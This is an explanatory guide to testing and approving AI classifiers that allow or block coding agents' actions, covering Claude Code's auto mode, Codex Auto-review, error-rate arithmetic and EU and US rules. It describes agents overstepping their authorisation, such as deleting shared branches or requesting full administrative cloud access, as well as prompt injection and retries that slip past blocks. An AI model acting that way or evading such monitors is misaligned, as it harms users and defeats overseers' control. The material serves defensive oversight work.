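# Approving an AI classifier that allows or blocks agents' actions: testing, sign-off and monitoring

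## What an action classifier does and how it can fail

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, send messages, edit files and change records. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the two products described below, are agents for programming. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by running commands on the developer's computer, sometimes for hours.

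An agent that can delete files may delete the wrong one. The older safeguard is the permission prompt, which pauses the agent before each risky step until a person approves or refuses it. This is slow, and people end up approving nearly everything. Users approve 93% of prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Other users turn the prompts off and accept the risk.

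An action classifier offers a way around that choice. It is a second model that reads each action the agent proposes and, before the action runs, allows it, blocks it, or refers it to a person. An organisation that installs one moves many small security decisions to a model from staff who previously approved actions themselves. Whether that is wise depends on how often the classifier makes mistakes and what their consequences are.

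### One action, from proposal to execution

In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and copies may be stored on the developer's machine, a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

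With a classifier in place, the software around the agent holds that command back as a line of text while the checks run, so every branch still exists.

The software first checks a command against fixed permission rules written in advance. A deny rule blocks the command, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule refers it to a person. These rules are predictable but very literal. Anthropic's configuration reference for auto mode gives the example of a rule that requires human approval for any command beginning with "git push", which uploads code to a server. The rule doesn't catch the same upload if the agent puts an extra option between the two words. An allow rule for a harmless-looking command can also let through a destructive argument that the rule's writer never thought of.

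If no rule settles the matter, the classifier assesses the command against a written policy and the user's request. Here Anthropic's design blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent then receives the refusal with a reason, and can look for a safer route, such as deleting only the local copies. If the classifier had allowed the command, the deletion would have gone ahead immediately without anyone checking it.

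In both products below, the classifier itself can only allow or block an action. A person is asked a question when an ask rule applies, after a long run of blocks, or when the agent stops and asks after being refused.

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) distinguishes instructions in a project file, which are advisory, from permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which are enforced. (A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach.) A classifier doesn't fit neatly into either group. The software enforces the classifier's decision, but that decision depends on a model's interpretation of the situation, which can be wrong.

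### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic built auto mode around four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user would approve, or it may misjudge what a command will affect. It may follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, which is called prompt injection. The model may also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote in March that it was not seeing this in practice. The company tuned the classifier to overeagerness and mistakes because its log held real examples of both.

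Actions pass through three tiers. Tier one allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and actions permitted by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that permits every Python script, because they would let the most damaging commands bypass the classifier. Tier two lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, where the developer can inspect past changes in version control. Everything else goes to tier three, the classifier: shell commands, web requests, external tools, changes outside the project, and requests to launch helper agents.

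The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass it. When it flags one, a second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before answering. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of benign actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the two stages together also let through more of a set of 52 real overeager actions, 17% compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. Since the second stage can only release actions the first has flagged, it must have released roughly one in ten of the overeager actions after the first stage caught them. Anthropic accepted this higher miss rate to keep the tool usable.

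The classifier's input is unusual. In the March version, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not argue for its action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed to it. It also removed tool results, because hostile instructions usually arrive there. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent when something looks like an attack.

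Withholding material leaves the classifier unable to check some actions. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. When Anthropic tested adding the agent's messages and the tool results, however, the classifier performed worse on the overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

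Anthropic has since restored some context. According to its current documentation, *Permission modes*, the classifier now also reads the project's standing instruction file, and before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. In most cases, the classifier still doesn't see tool results.

After a block, the session continues and the agent can try something else. An agent that keeps trying variants therefore gets several chances at a mistaken "allow". If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time, and at least one of ten more than 80% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but a limit is still needed. Auto mode pauses after 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total, and the ordinary permission prompts return. Users cannot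 change these numbers. In March, the software ended a run at the limit if no person was present. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action in such runs and the agent carries on working.

Auto mode went from preview to default in under five months. Anthropic released it on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) warned that the classifier might still allow some risky actions and block some benign ones. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, while business customers on the Enterprise plan and on cloud platforms would still have to opt in. An update of 22 October extended the default to most Claude apps on those three plans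 from the following week. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and code-editor sessions start in auto mode on every plan and provider unless a setting overrides it, except in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, where they start in manual mode.

So an organisation may already have an action classifier without having chosen one. Administrators can switch auto mode off or set a different default. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

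### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit within a designated folder and run local commands without review. Network access is off by default. When the agent needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, it files a request. Before April 2026, that request went to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the replacement OpenAI released that month, in which a separate Codex agent reads the request and approves or denies it.

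The reviewer is separate from the main agent because the main agent is trained to finish the user's task, which can lead it to treat a boundary as an obstacle to get around. The reviewer's only task is to judge a single proposed crossing, based on the user's intent, the surrounding context, the security policy and the likely damage.

OpenAI's reviewer also receives more information than its counterpart in Claude Code. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, it typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact action the agent is requesting. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. Because it receives tool outputs, the reviewer can often tell where a job name came from, which auto mode's classifier cannot. But those outputs can also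 carry an attacker's text to the reviewer. The two companies have resolved this tradeoff differently, and no published test isolates the effect of that choice.

OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way forward, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In manual mode, it would have stopped for approval 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues add that the ratios depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox configuration.

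The approval rate of about 99% of reviewed requests doesn't show whether the reviewer is careless or accurate. If nearly all requests are harmless, even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the snapshot doesn't separate the seven denials into right and wrong ones. OpenAI used constructed cases to test the reviewer on dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and let through 9.7%. That 9.7% and Anthropic's 17% come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the two products.

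Auto-review interrupts the agent's current turn after 3 consecutive denials, or after 10 denials in the last 50 reviews. A user can override a denial, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and may still deny it.

In both designs, some actions can run without the classifier checking them. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a model could take actions within the sandbox that never reach Auto-review, and in Claude Code, ordinary edits to project files also skip the classifier.

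### Misses, false blocks and missing answers

A *dangerous action* is one that would cause harm the user did not authorise, as the organisation's written policy defines it. A *miss* occurs when the classifier allows a dangerous action, and the *miss rate* (false-negative rate) is the share of all dangerous actions that it allows. A *false block* occurs when the classifier blocks a legitimate action, and the *false-block rate* (false-positive rate) is the share of all legitimate actions that it blocks.

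Authorisation is part of the definition, so the text of a command is not enough to classify it. A force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, is legitimate when the user has asked for it on that branch, but dangerous when the user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code) and the agent chose the method. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but then accepted something that looked like consent, such as a loosely worded request or an earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

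The classifier's answer is an *unusable verdict* if it is missing, late or unreadable. The surrounding software must then either block the action (*fail closed*) or let it run (*fail open*). Failing closed stops work whenever the classifier breaks down. If the software fails open instead, the agent runs unsupervised until the classifier is working again, perhaps without anybody noticing.

The same product can fail closed in one place and open in another. When Claude Code's auto mode gets no readable verdict on a proposed action, it fails closed by denying the action. When a helper agent has finished its work and the classifier is unavailable to review it, Claude Code fails open, delivering the helper's report to the main agent with a note to verify the work first. Anyone approving a classifier therefore has to ask whether it fails open or closed at each point where it operates.

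Unusable verdicts also need to be counted separately from judged denials. Claude Code displays the two differently, and Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. An organisation that records both as "blocked" will credit its classifier with catching dangerous actions during hours when the classifier was not working.

A single miss can do several kinds of damage. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to get a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked it. Otherwise, security would have suffered because anyone who later hijacked the agent or stole its credentials would have controlled the whole account. Privacy would have suffered too, since an administrator can usually open customer and staff records unrelated to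 billing. Even without an attacker, the agent could have misunderstood its next task and deleted systems that people depend on, which is a safety risk. Reviewers who each assess only one kind of risk, such as security or privacy, may all underrate an error like this one.

False blocks also do harm, though usually more slowly. The agent usually loses one attempt and finds another way. But a classifier might also stop an engineer's agent from cancelling a stolen password, which would give the thief more time to use it. Friction also leads people to turn the safeguard off. By Anthropic's count in August, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks.

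### An example company, and why most blocks are wrong

Ostrey Freight is an invented haulage company whose engineers use coding agents and whose systems hold customers' names and addresses. Every figure about it is an assumption. In a month, 100,000 actions reach its action classifier, and 100 of them are dangerous. The *base rate*, the share of actions reaching the classifier that are dangerous, is therefore 0.1%.

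Suppose also that Ostrey's classifier performs as Anthropic's did in March 2026, with 17% of dangerous actions missed (a figure that rests on only 52 cases) and 0.4% of legitimate ones falsely blocked, and that it always returns a usable verdict. The month then looks like this, in rounded numbers:

| | Classifier allows | Classifier blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 17 | 83 | 100 |
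| Legitimate actions | 99,500 | 400 | 99,900 |
| All actions | 99,517 | 483 | 100,000 |

Seventeen dangerous actions run. The classifier stops 83, and in doing so it also stops about 400 that were fine. Of the 483 blocks, 83 are right, or about 17%. (That this matches the 17% miss rate is a coincidence. The two numbers measure different things and move independently.)

Readers who meet this result for the first time tend to suspect a mistake, because a false-block rate of 0.4% sounds tiny. It is tiny, but it applies to 99,900 actions, while the 83% catch rate applies to 100. Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-block rate. The share of blocks that are right is then

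*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on *b*, even when the classifier itself is no better or worse. With 10 dangerous actions a month instead of 100, about 2% of the same classifier's blocks would be correct. With 1,000, about 68% would be correct, although 170 dangerous actions would get through. Half of the blocks would be correct at around 480 dangerous actions in 100,000.

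Ostrey could not use Anthropic's or OpenAI's base rate, because the rate depends on what Ostrey's agents do and on how many actions the fixed rules and the sandbox remove before they reach the classifier. If a company's rules allow more harmless commands automatically, fewer legitimate actions reach its classifier. The base rate then rises and a larger share of the blocks is correct, provided the rules don't also let dangerous actions through.

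The classifier is still useful even though most of its blocks are wrong. Without it, and with nobody reviewing, all 100 dangerous actions would have run. But an engineer at Ostrey who looks into the blocks will find nearly five false alarms for every real one, and may start overriding blocks out of habit, which is how the permission prompts failed.

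## How much review the classifier needs, and which laws apply

Some of Ostrey's 100 dangerous actions a month would do more damage than others. A bad edit to a test file wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, while a bad deletion of live customer records could stop deliveries for days. Careful testing is expensive, so Ostrey should decide which actions need it before deciding how to test. It then has to check whether any law requires more, though the main AI laws do not for an ordinary private company in December 2026.

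### Rating each action

No regulator prescribes a method for deciding how deep the review should be. A workable method starts by listing every kind of action the classifier may allow. Ostrey should base the list on the tools and passwords its agents have, because an agent with delete rights on a database can delete records even if no engineer has ever asked it to. Ostrey can remove actions that a fixed deny rule or the sandbox always stops. Actions that run without reaching the classifier, such as edits to project files in Claude Code, need a separate list because tests of the classifier don't cover them.

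Ostrey then rates each action on three scales, always for the worst single command the agent could issue.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The same user can undo it in minutes | A restore takes hours or loses some data | Nobody can undo it |
| Reach | One engineer's working copy | A team or an internal system | Customers, the public or the whole company |
| Data sensitivity | Nothing personal or secret | Internal business data | Personal data, passwords or keys |

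The highest of the three ratings determines whether the review is light, standard or full. Averaging them would let harmless data and a narrow reach offset irreversible damage. Using the highest rating sometimes leads to too much review. For example, an agent deleting an engineer's unsaved notes rates high because the notes can't be recovered, even though only one person is affected. Ostrey can write exceptions for such cases, provided it does so before seeing any test results.

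The depth of review also goes up one level if the classifier replaces a person who now decides before the action runs, and nobody else will check the result before it can do harm. If the depth is already full, the person keeps approving each action until the classifier has passed its tests. A permission prompt counts as a human check, but a weak one, since users approve nearly all of them. A second engineer who reads the command and asks why anyone needs it is a stronger check, so Ostrey loses more by removing it.

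In a light review, a named owner reads the vendor's published results and checks the configuration. A standard review adds a test on Ostrey's own actions. A full review also needs a held-out test (cases the classifier's builders have never seen), deliberate attacks, and a reviewer who did not help build the system.

### Three actions at Ostrey

| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Data | Human check lost? | Depth |
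|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a test file | Low | Low | Low | No | Light |
| Sending customer data to an outside service | High | High | High | Yes | Full; a person approves meanwhile |
| Deleting production records | Medium or high | High | High | Yes | Full; a person approves meanwhile |

Version control keeps the old copy of a test file, and a colleague reads the change before it joins the main code. The low ratings still depend on two assumptions. The first is that the file holds only invented data, which may be false because engineers sometimes copy real customer records into tests. The second is that the tests don't run automatically on a server that holds live passwords. If they do, an edited test file is a program with access to those passwords, and the action needs a full review.

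When customer data leaves the company, Ostrey can ask the recipient to delete it but cannot make sure that every copy is gone. But some transfers are routine. Ostrey might send delivery addresses to a mapping service every hour, so a rule against all transfers would stop the business. A network rule that permits only approved destinations removes much of the danger before the classifier runs. The classifier must still detect when the agent sends the wrong data to an approved destination, which it may be unable to do without access to the file's contents.

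For production records, the reversibility rating depends on the backup. It is medium if Ostrey has recently practised a restore and the agent's credentials cannot reach the backup, and high otherwise. The action needs a full review either way, because the outage would affect customers while engineers restored the data. Ostrey can avoid that review by removing the agent's delete rights, which takes the action off the list and is usually less work than proving that a classifier can judge it.

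An average miss rate is not enough for such actions. Suppose 5 of Ostrey's 100 dangerous actions a month would delete production records, and the classifier misses 17% of those, as it does overall. It would then allow about ten wrongful deletions a year, whereas the same miss rate for deletions of test files would hardly matter.

Ostrey should also rate sequences of actions. An agent might copy customer addresses into a test folder, which looks like ordinary project work, and later upload that folder as part of a bug report. A classifier that checks one action at a time could allow both steps. Ostrey should review the ratings whenever an agent gains a tool or a password.

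### When the EU AI Act treats a classifier as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under the Act, a *provider* develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, while a *deployer* uses the system at work. Anthropic is the provider of auto mode, and a company that switches it on is a deployer. If Ostrey built a classifier for its own agents, it would be both.

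A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, toy or medical device, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure.

An action classifier is a safety component in the everyday sense, but the legal definition is narrower. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, rewrote that definition. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose. As the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out, the failure test covers systems that seem to have nothing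 to do with safety.

The amended Act excludes systems that serve only convenience, automation or efficiency in ways unrelated to safety, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. Vendors might want to claim this exclusion because customers adopt these classifiers largely to avoid permission prompts. But a classifier that guards an agent in a hospital's equipment network would not fall outside the definition just because its vendor marketed it as a time-saver.

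Even a true safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to one of the regulated products or Annex III uses. Ostrey's classifier guards programming agents at a haulage company, not a regulated product such as a lift or medical device. Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, but a haulier's customer database does not manage traffic. On these facts, the classifier is very probably not high-risk, even if someone argues that deleted records are damaged property.

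The answer changes for an electricity company whose agent can issue switching commands to the grid. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the European Commission's draft guidance treats the supervision of another system that performs a safety function as covered. A classifier that blocks dangerous switching commands could well qualify as a safety component.

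The same draft guidance leaves out AI used solely for cybersecurity in critical infrastructure. A filter that looks only for an attacker's planted instructions may fall under this exception, but the classifiers in Claude Code and Codex also stop an agent's own mistakes. An operator that wants to rely on the exception would have to show that its classifier has no such second purpose. According to Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, the Commission's view is that a system with human involvement can still be high-risk, because that status depends on the system's intended purpose.

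That purpose comes mainly from the provider's documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a general tool can count as high-risk if its documents present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. They are still the best available indication of how regulators will approach a doubtful case, so a buyer has good reason to ask for the vendor's statement of intended purpose before approval.

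A deployer can also change its own legal position by using a system for a new purpose. If Ostrey started using the record of blocked actions to rate its engineers, the classifier could become high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Article 25 would then make Ostrey the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original vendor would have to cooperate and hand over documentation, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

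A classifier may also be an ordinary part of a larger high-risk system. If a company sells an agent that screens job applicants, the Act's requirements apply to the whole agent, including the classifier that limits its actions. The agent's provider needs a written agreement with the classifier's supplier covering the information and technical access needed to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

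### What the high-risk rules require, and from when

The main duties do not apply yet, because the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) says these dates are fixed. Lawmakers did not tie them to the publication of technical standards, so a company should not plan on another delay.

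The Omnibus did not amend Articles 9, 14, 15, 26 or 73, which contain most of what matters for an action classifier. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act, so checking an article is easier than it would be with the two regulations side by side.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must test the system against measures and probability thresholds it defined in advance. For an action classifier, the thresholds would naturally include a maximum miss rate for each serious kind of action. The Act doesn't specify a rate, so the provider has to choose and justify one.

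Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Overall accuracy would be nearly meaningless for an action classifier, because at Ostrey's base rate of 0.1%, a classifier that allowed every action would be right 99.9% of the time. A useful declaration would give the miss rate and the false-block rate separately. Article 15 also requires resilience against errors and attacks, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. A provider should therefore be able to explain what happens when the classifier returns no usable verdict.

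Article 14, on human oversight, is awkward to apply to a product designed to remove people from individual decisions. It does not require a person to approve every action, but people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Depending on the risk, having staff in a control room who monitor the agents and can halt them might satisfy this, but a setting that one administrator chose last year and nobody has looked at since probably would not.

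Article 26 gives deployers a shorter list of duties. They must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to trained people with real authority, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that a public authority must not use such a system if it is not registered in the EU database. Article 26 does not require deployers to test the system themselves before switching it on. They may rely on the provider's tests, even though the provider has never seen their agents, rules or data.

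Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data after release, under a written monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III duties begin. Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and grave disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider normally has up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, but only 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a critical-infrastructure disruption. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

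These reports usually go to a national authority. Under the Omnibus, they go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, when the same company supplies both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. This would apply to Anthropic or OpenAI if one of their classifiers became high-risk because of an employment use. National authorities still oversee critical-infrastructure systems, so the regulator for an electricity company's grid may differ from its vendor's regulator.

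A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. This exemption is unreliable for action classifiers because vendors revise them often. Auto mode's classifier, for example, gained a new input within months of its release. It is still unsettled whether a change of that size counts as significant, and a company relying on the exemption would have to reassess this at every update. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems intended for their use comply, even if the design never changes.

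The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of most of these articles, which could matter if Ostrey let agents direct automated forklifts. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and those must apply by 2 August 2028.

If Ostrey uses agents in the EU, Article 4 of the AI Act already requires it, like every provider and deployer, to take measures that support its staff's AI literacy. An hour's training on what the classifier can miss would be a sensible measure. The amended article doesn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge or require testing of the system.

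### US federal agencies

The closest American counterpart is memorandum M-25-21, which binds only the government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued it in April 2025 to replace a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. It applies until OMB withdraws or replaces it, so an agency should confirm its status with OMB before approving a classifier. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

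The law firm Hunton reports that AI is "high-impact" under the memorandum when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. An action classifier meets this definition only in some settings. If an agency's agent can stop a benefit payment, and the classifier's "allow" is the last decision before that happens, it is hard to argue that the classifier's output is not a principal basis for the action. A classifier that only lets an agent reformat internal code has no such effect. The agency should assess the agent and the classifier together, because otherwise each team could claim that the other's system makes the decision.

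High-impact AI must be tested before deployment. The tests should simulate the outcomes the agency expects in real use, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. So a high score on a vendor's general test set would not be enough. An agency that cannot inspect the vendor's model may query the service and study its answers, or give the vendor test cases and get the results.

The agency must also write an impact assessment that sets out the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on the public, and the findings of an independent review. Brookings, a Washington research institute, says the memorandum kept these safeguards from its predecessor, along with continuous monitoring and meaningful opportunities for human intervention. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices to the high-impact AI they use.

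An agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would seriously obstruct critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who promote adoption, although it also makes them responsible for reducing the risks of higher-impact AI. Promoting adoption can conflict with enforcing the requirements, so anyone who reviews a waiver should consider that conflict when reading the written reasons.

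### State laws

California's two new laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, deal with the people who assess AI. SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems and models. The California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary and says it starts on 1 January. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires Ostrey to hire one of these organisations or auditors to examine its classifier, but it could, and the new standards might make the result more credible.

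New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. They must publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents. Such a developer might list an action classifier among its safeguards, but the Act sets no miss rate for the classifier, and a customer such as Ostrey has no duty under it. Before relying on Illinois' SB 315 or dismissing it, a company needs to check whether its definitions cover businesses that only use a model, or just the developers of frontier models.

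### Voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The framework is not specific to agents, but its recommendation to measure a system's performance in conditions similar to those where it will run applies directly to them. For Ostrey, that means testing with its own commands, permission rules and policy. NIST also began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, and those standards are meant to be voluntary too.

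Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published more relevant guidance in January 2026, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data access at the start, and to decide which actions need a person's approval. Its risk factors include whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data is, and whether the agent can change things or only read them. These overlap heavily with Ostrey's ratings. The framework is not legally binding, even for companies in Singapore.

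### Who must show what, and when

The AI Act, M-25-21, the two California laws and the RAISE Act do not require an ordinary private company to test an action classifier before using it on its own programming agents. Once the EU's high-risk duties begin, the testing duty will apply to providers, and to deployers only if they become providers themselves. Other rules may call for an assessment, such as data-protection law if the classifier reads personal data, or model-risk guidance if the company is a bank. The company therefore decides for itself whether to carry out the full review for Ostrey's most dangerous actions.

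| Who | What the rules require | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU provider of a high-risk classifier, or of a high-risk system that contains one | Tests against thresholds set in advance, risk management, declared accuracy, means of human oversight, a monitoring plan and incident reports | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU deployer of such a system | Trained overseers, monitoring, logs and notice to workers; no pre-deployment test of its own | The same dates |
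| Any provider or deployer under the AI Act | Measures to support staff AI literacy | Already applies |
| US federal agency with a high-impact use | Pre-deployment test, impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight, unless the Chief AI Officer grants a waiver | April 2026, while M-25-21 remains in force |
| Large frontier developer under New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports; no specific test of an action classifier | 1 January 2027 |
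| Company that seeks an assessment under California's SB 813 | Nothing compulsory; the company chooses to take part | 1 January 2027 |
| Organisation that follows NIST's or Singapore's guidance | Nothing compulsory; both recommend assessing risks before deployment | Available now |
| Private company like Ostrey, outside the high-risk uses | No pre-deployment test of the classifier under any of the laws above | No date set |

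## Setting the pass marks before testing

Ostrey now knows which actions need a full review. It should next decide what test result would be good enough, and write that down as a pass mark before anyone runs a test. Suppose the classifier misses 12% of dangerous actions. A team without a pass mark will probably call this a success because it beats Anthropic's 17%, especially after months of work. If the team had already worked out that Ostrey can only tolerate a miss rate below 2%, the same result would be an obvious failure.

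Researchers can also be tempted to set a threshold after seeing their results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of supervising an agent. Participants completed 94% of the required actions when they approved every step and 97% when a model handled some of the approvals. Yan doesn't claim that the designs were equivalent on this measure, because the study plan didn't specify how small a difference had to be for two results to count as equal.

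Pass marks should also cover both the miss rate and the false-block rate. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of checks on agents' actions, recommends stating targets for the two together. Vendors sometimes publish a single score for how well a model separates safe actions from dangerous ones, but a buyer cannot work out either rate from it.

### How many misses Ostrey can afford

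The miss rate matters because of the harm that follows from it, so the calculation starts from harm:

serious incidents a year = dangerous actions a year × miss rate × chance that a missed action does serious harm.

Ostrey's 100 dangerous actions a month make 1,200 a year. Assume that 5% of them would do serious harm if they ran, which fits the earlier assumption that 5 in every 100 would delete production records. With Anthropic's miss rate of 17%, Ostrey should expect

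1,200 × 0.17 × 0.05 = 10.2 serious incidents a year.

Suppose Ostrey's directors decide that the company can absorb one such incident a year on average. Turning the formula round gives the highest miss rate they can accept:

1 / (1,200 × 0.05) = 1/60, or about 1.7%.

Of the year's dangerous actions, 60 would do serious harm, and the classifier may let through at most one of those 60. This limit is ten times stricter than the result Anthropic published in March.

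If incidents average one a year and occur independently of each other, about a quarter of years will have two or more. Directors who wanted a 90% chance of a year without any would need a miss rate below 0.2%.

The formula also assumes the classifier is equally likely to miss serious and trivial actions, which may not be true. A classifier that missed 20% of trivial actions and 1% of serious ones would have an overall miss rate of 19%, and Ostrey could still accept it. The reverse pattern would be disastrous despite the low overall miss rate. The 1.7% should therefore apply to the actions that Ostrey rated for full review, and the test report should give their results separately.

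The number of dangerous actions is the least certain input, partly because it depends on the classifier itself. A blocked agent tries something else, and its second attempt may be dangerous too. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a gate in front of the agent. One gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 other attacks succeeded only when the gate was there. An estimate from unblocked agents could therefore be too high or too low. Also, if Ostrey's engineers use agents twice as much next year, the acceptable miss rate falls to about 0.8%.

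### Dividing the work with rules, sandboxes and backups

No vendor has published a 1.7% miss rate on real overeager actions. But Ostrey can reach the same limit by changing the other numbers in the formula. If fixed rules stop 90% of dangerous actions before they reach the classifier, 120 a year remain, and

120 × 0.17 × 0.05 = 1.02.

So an ordinary classifier behind good rules does about as well as an exceptional one without them. Backups instead reduce the chance of serious harm. If well-rehearsed restores cut that chance from 5% to 1%, the 17% classifier would lead to about two incidents a year without the rules, and about one every five years with them.

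Rules suit policies that a program can check exactly. Ray gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient by adding up the amounts, and it can stop all messages once the user has withdrawn access. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients requires judging whether the text contains personal data, but Ostrey can still let a program check the recipient and use the classifier only for the text.

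OpenAI divides the work in a similar way for its own staff. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Rules let through harmless commands, such as those that only read the state of a server, and administrators set requirements that users cannot override. Auto-review handles requests that cross the sandbox boundary. For Ostrey, the division might look like this:

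| Safeguard | What it handles | Number it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Deletion of production records, by taking away the agent's delete rights | Dangerous actions |
| Network rules and sandbox | Uploads to destinations that nobody has approved | Dangerous actions |
| Backups | Deletions that get through anyway | Chance of serious harm |
| Classifier | Whether a permitted kind of action fits what the user asked for | Miss rate |

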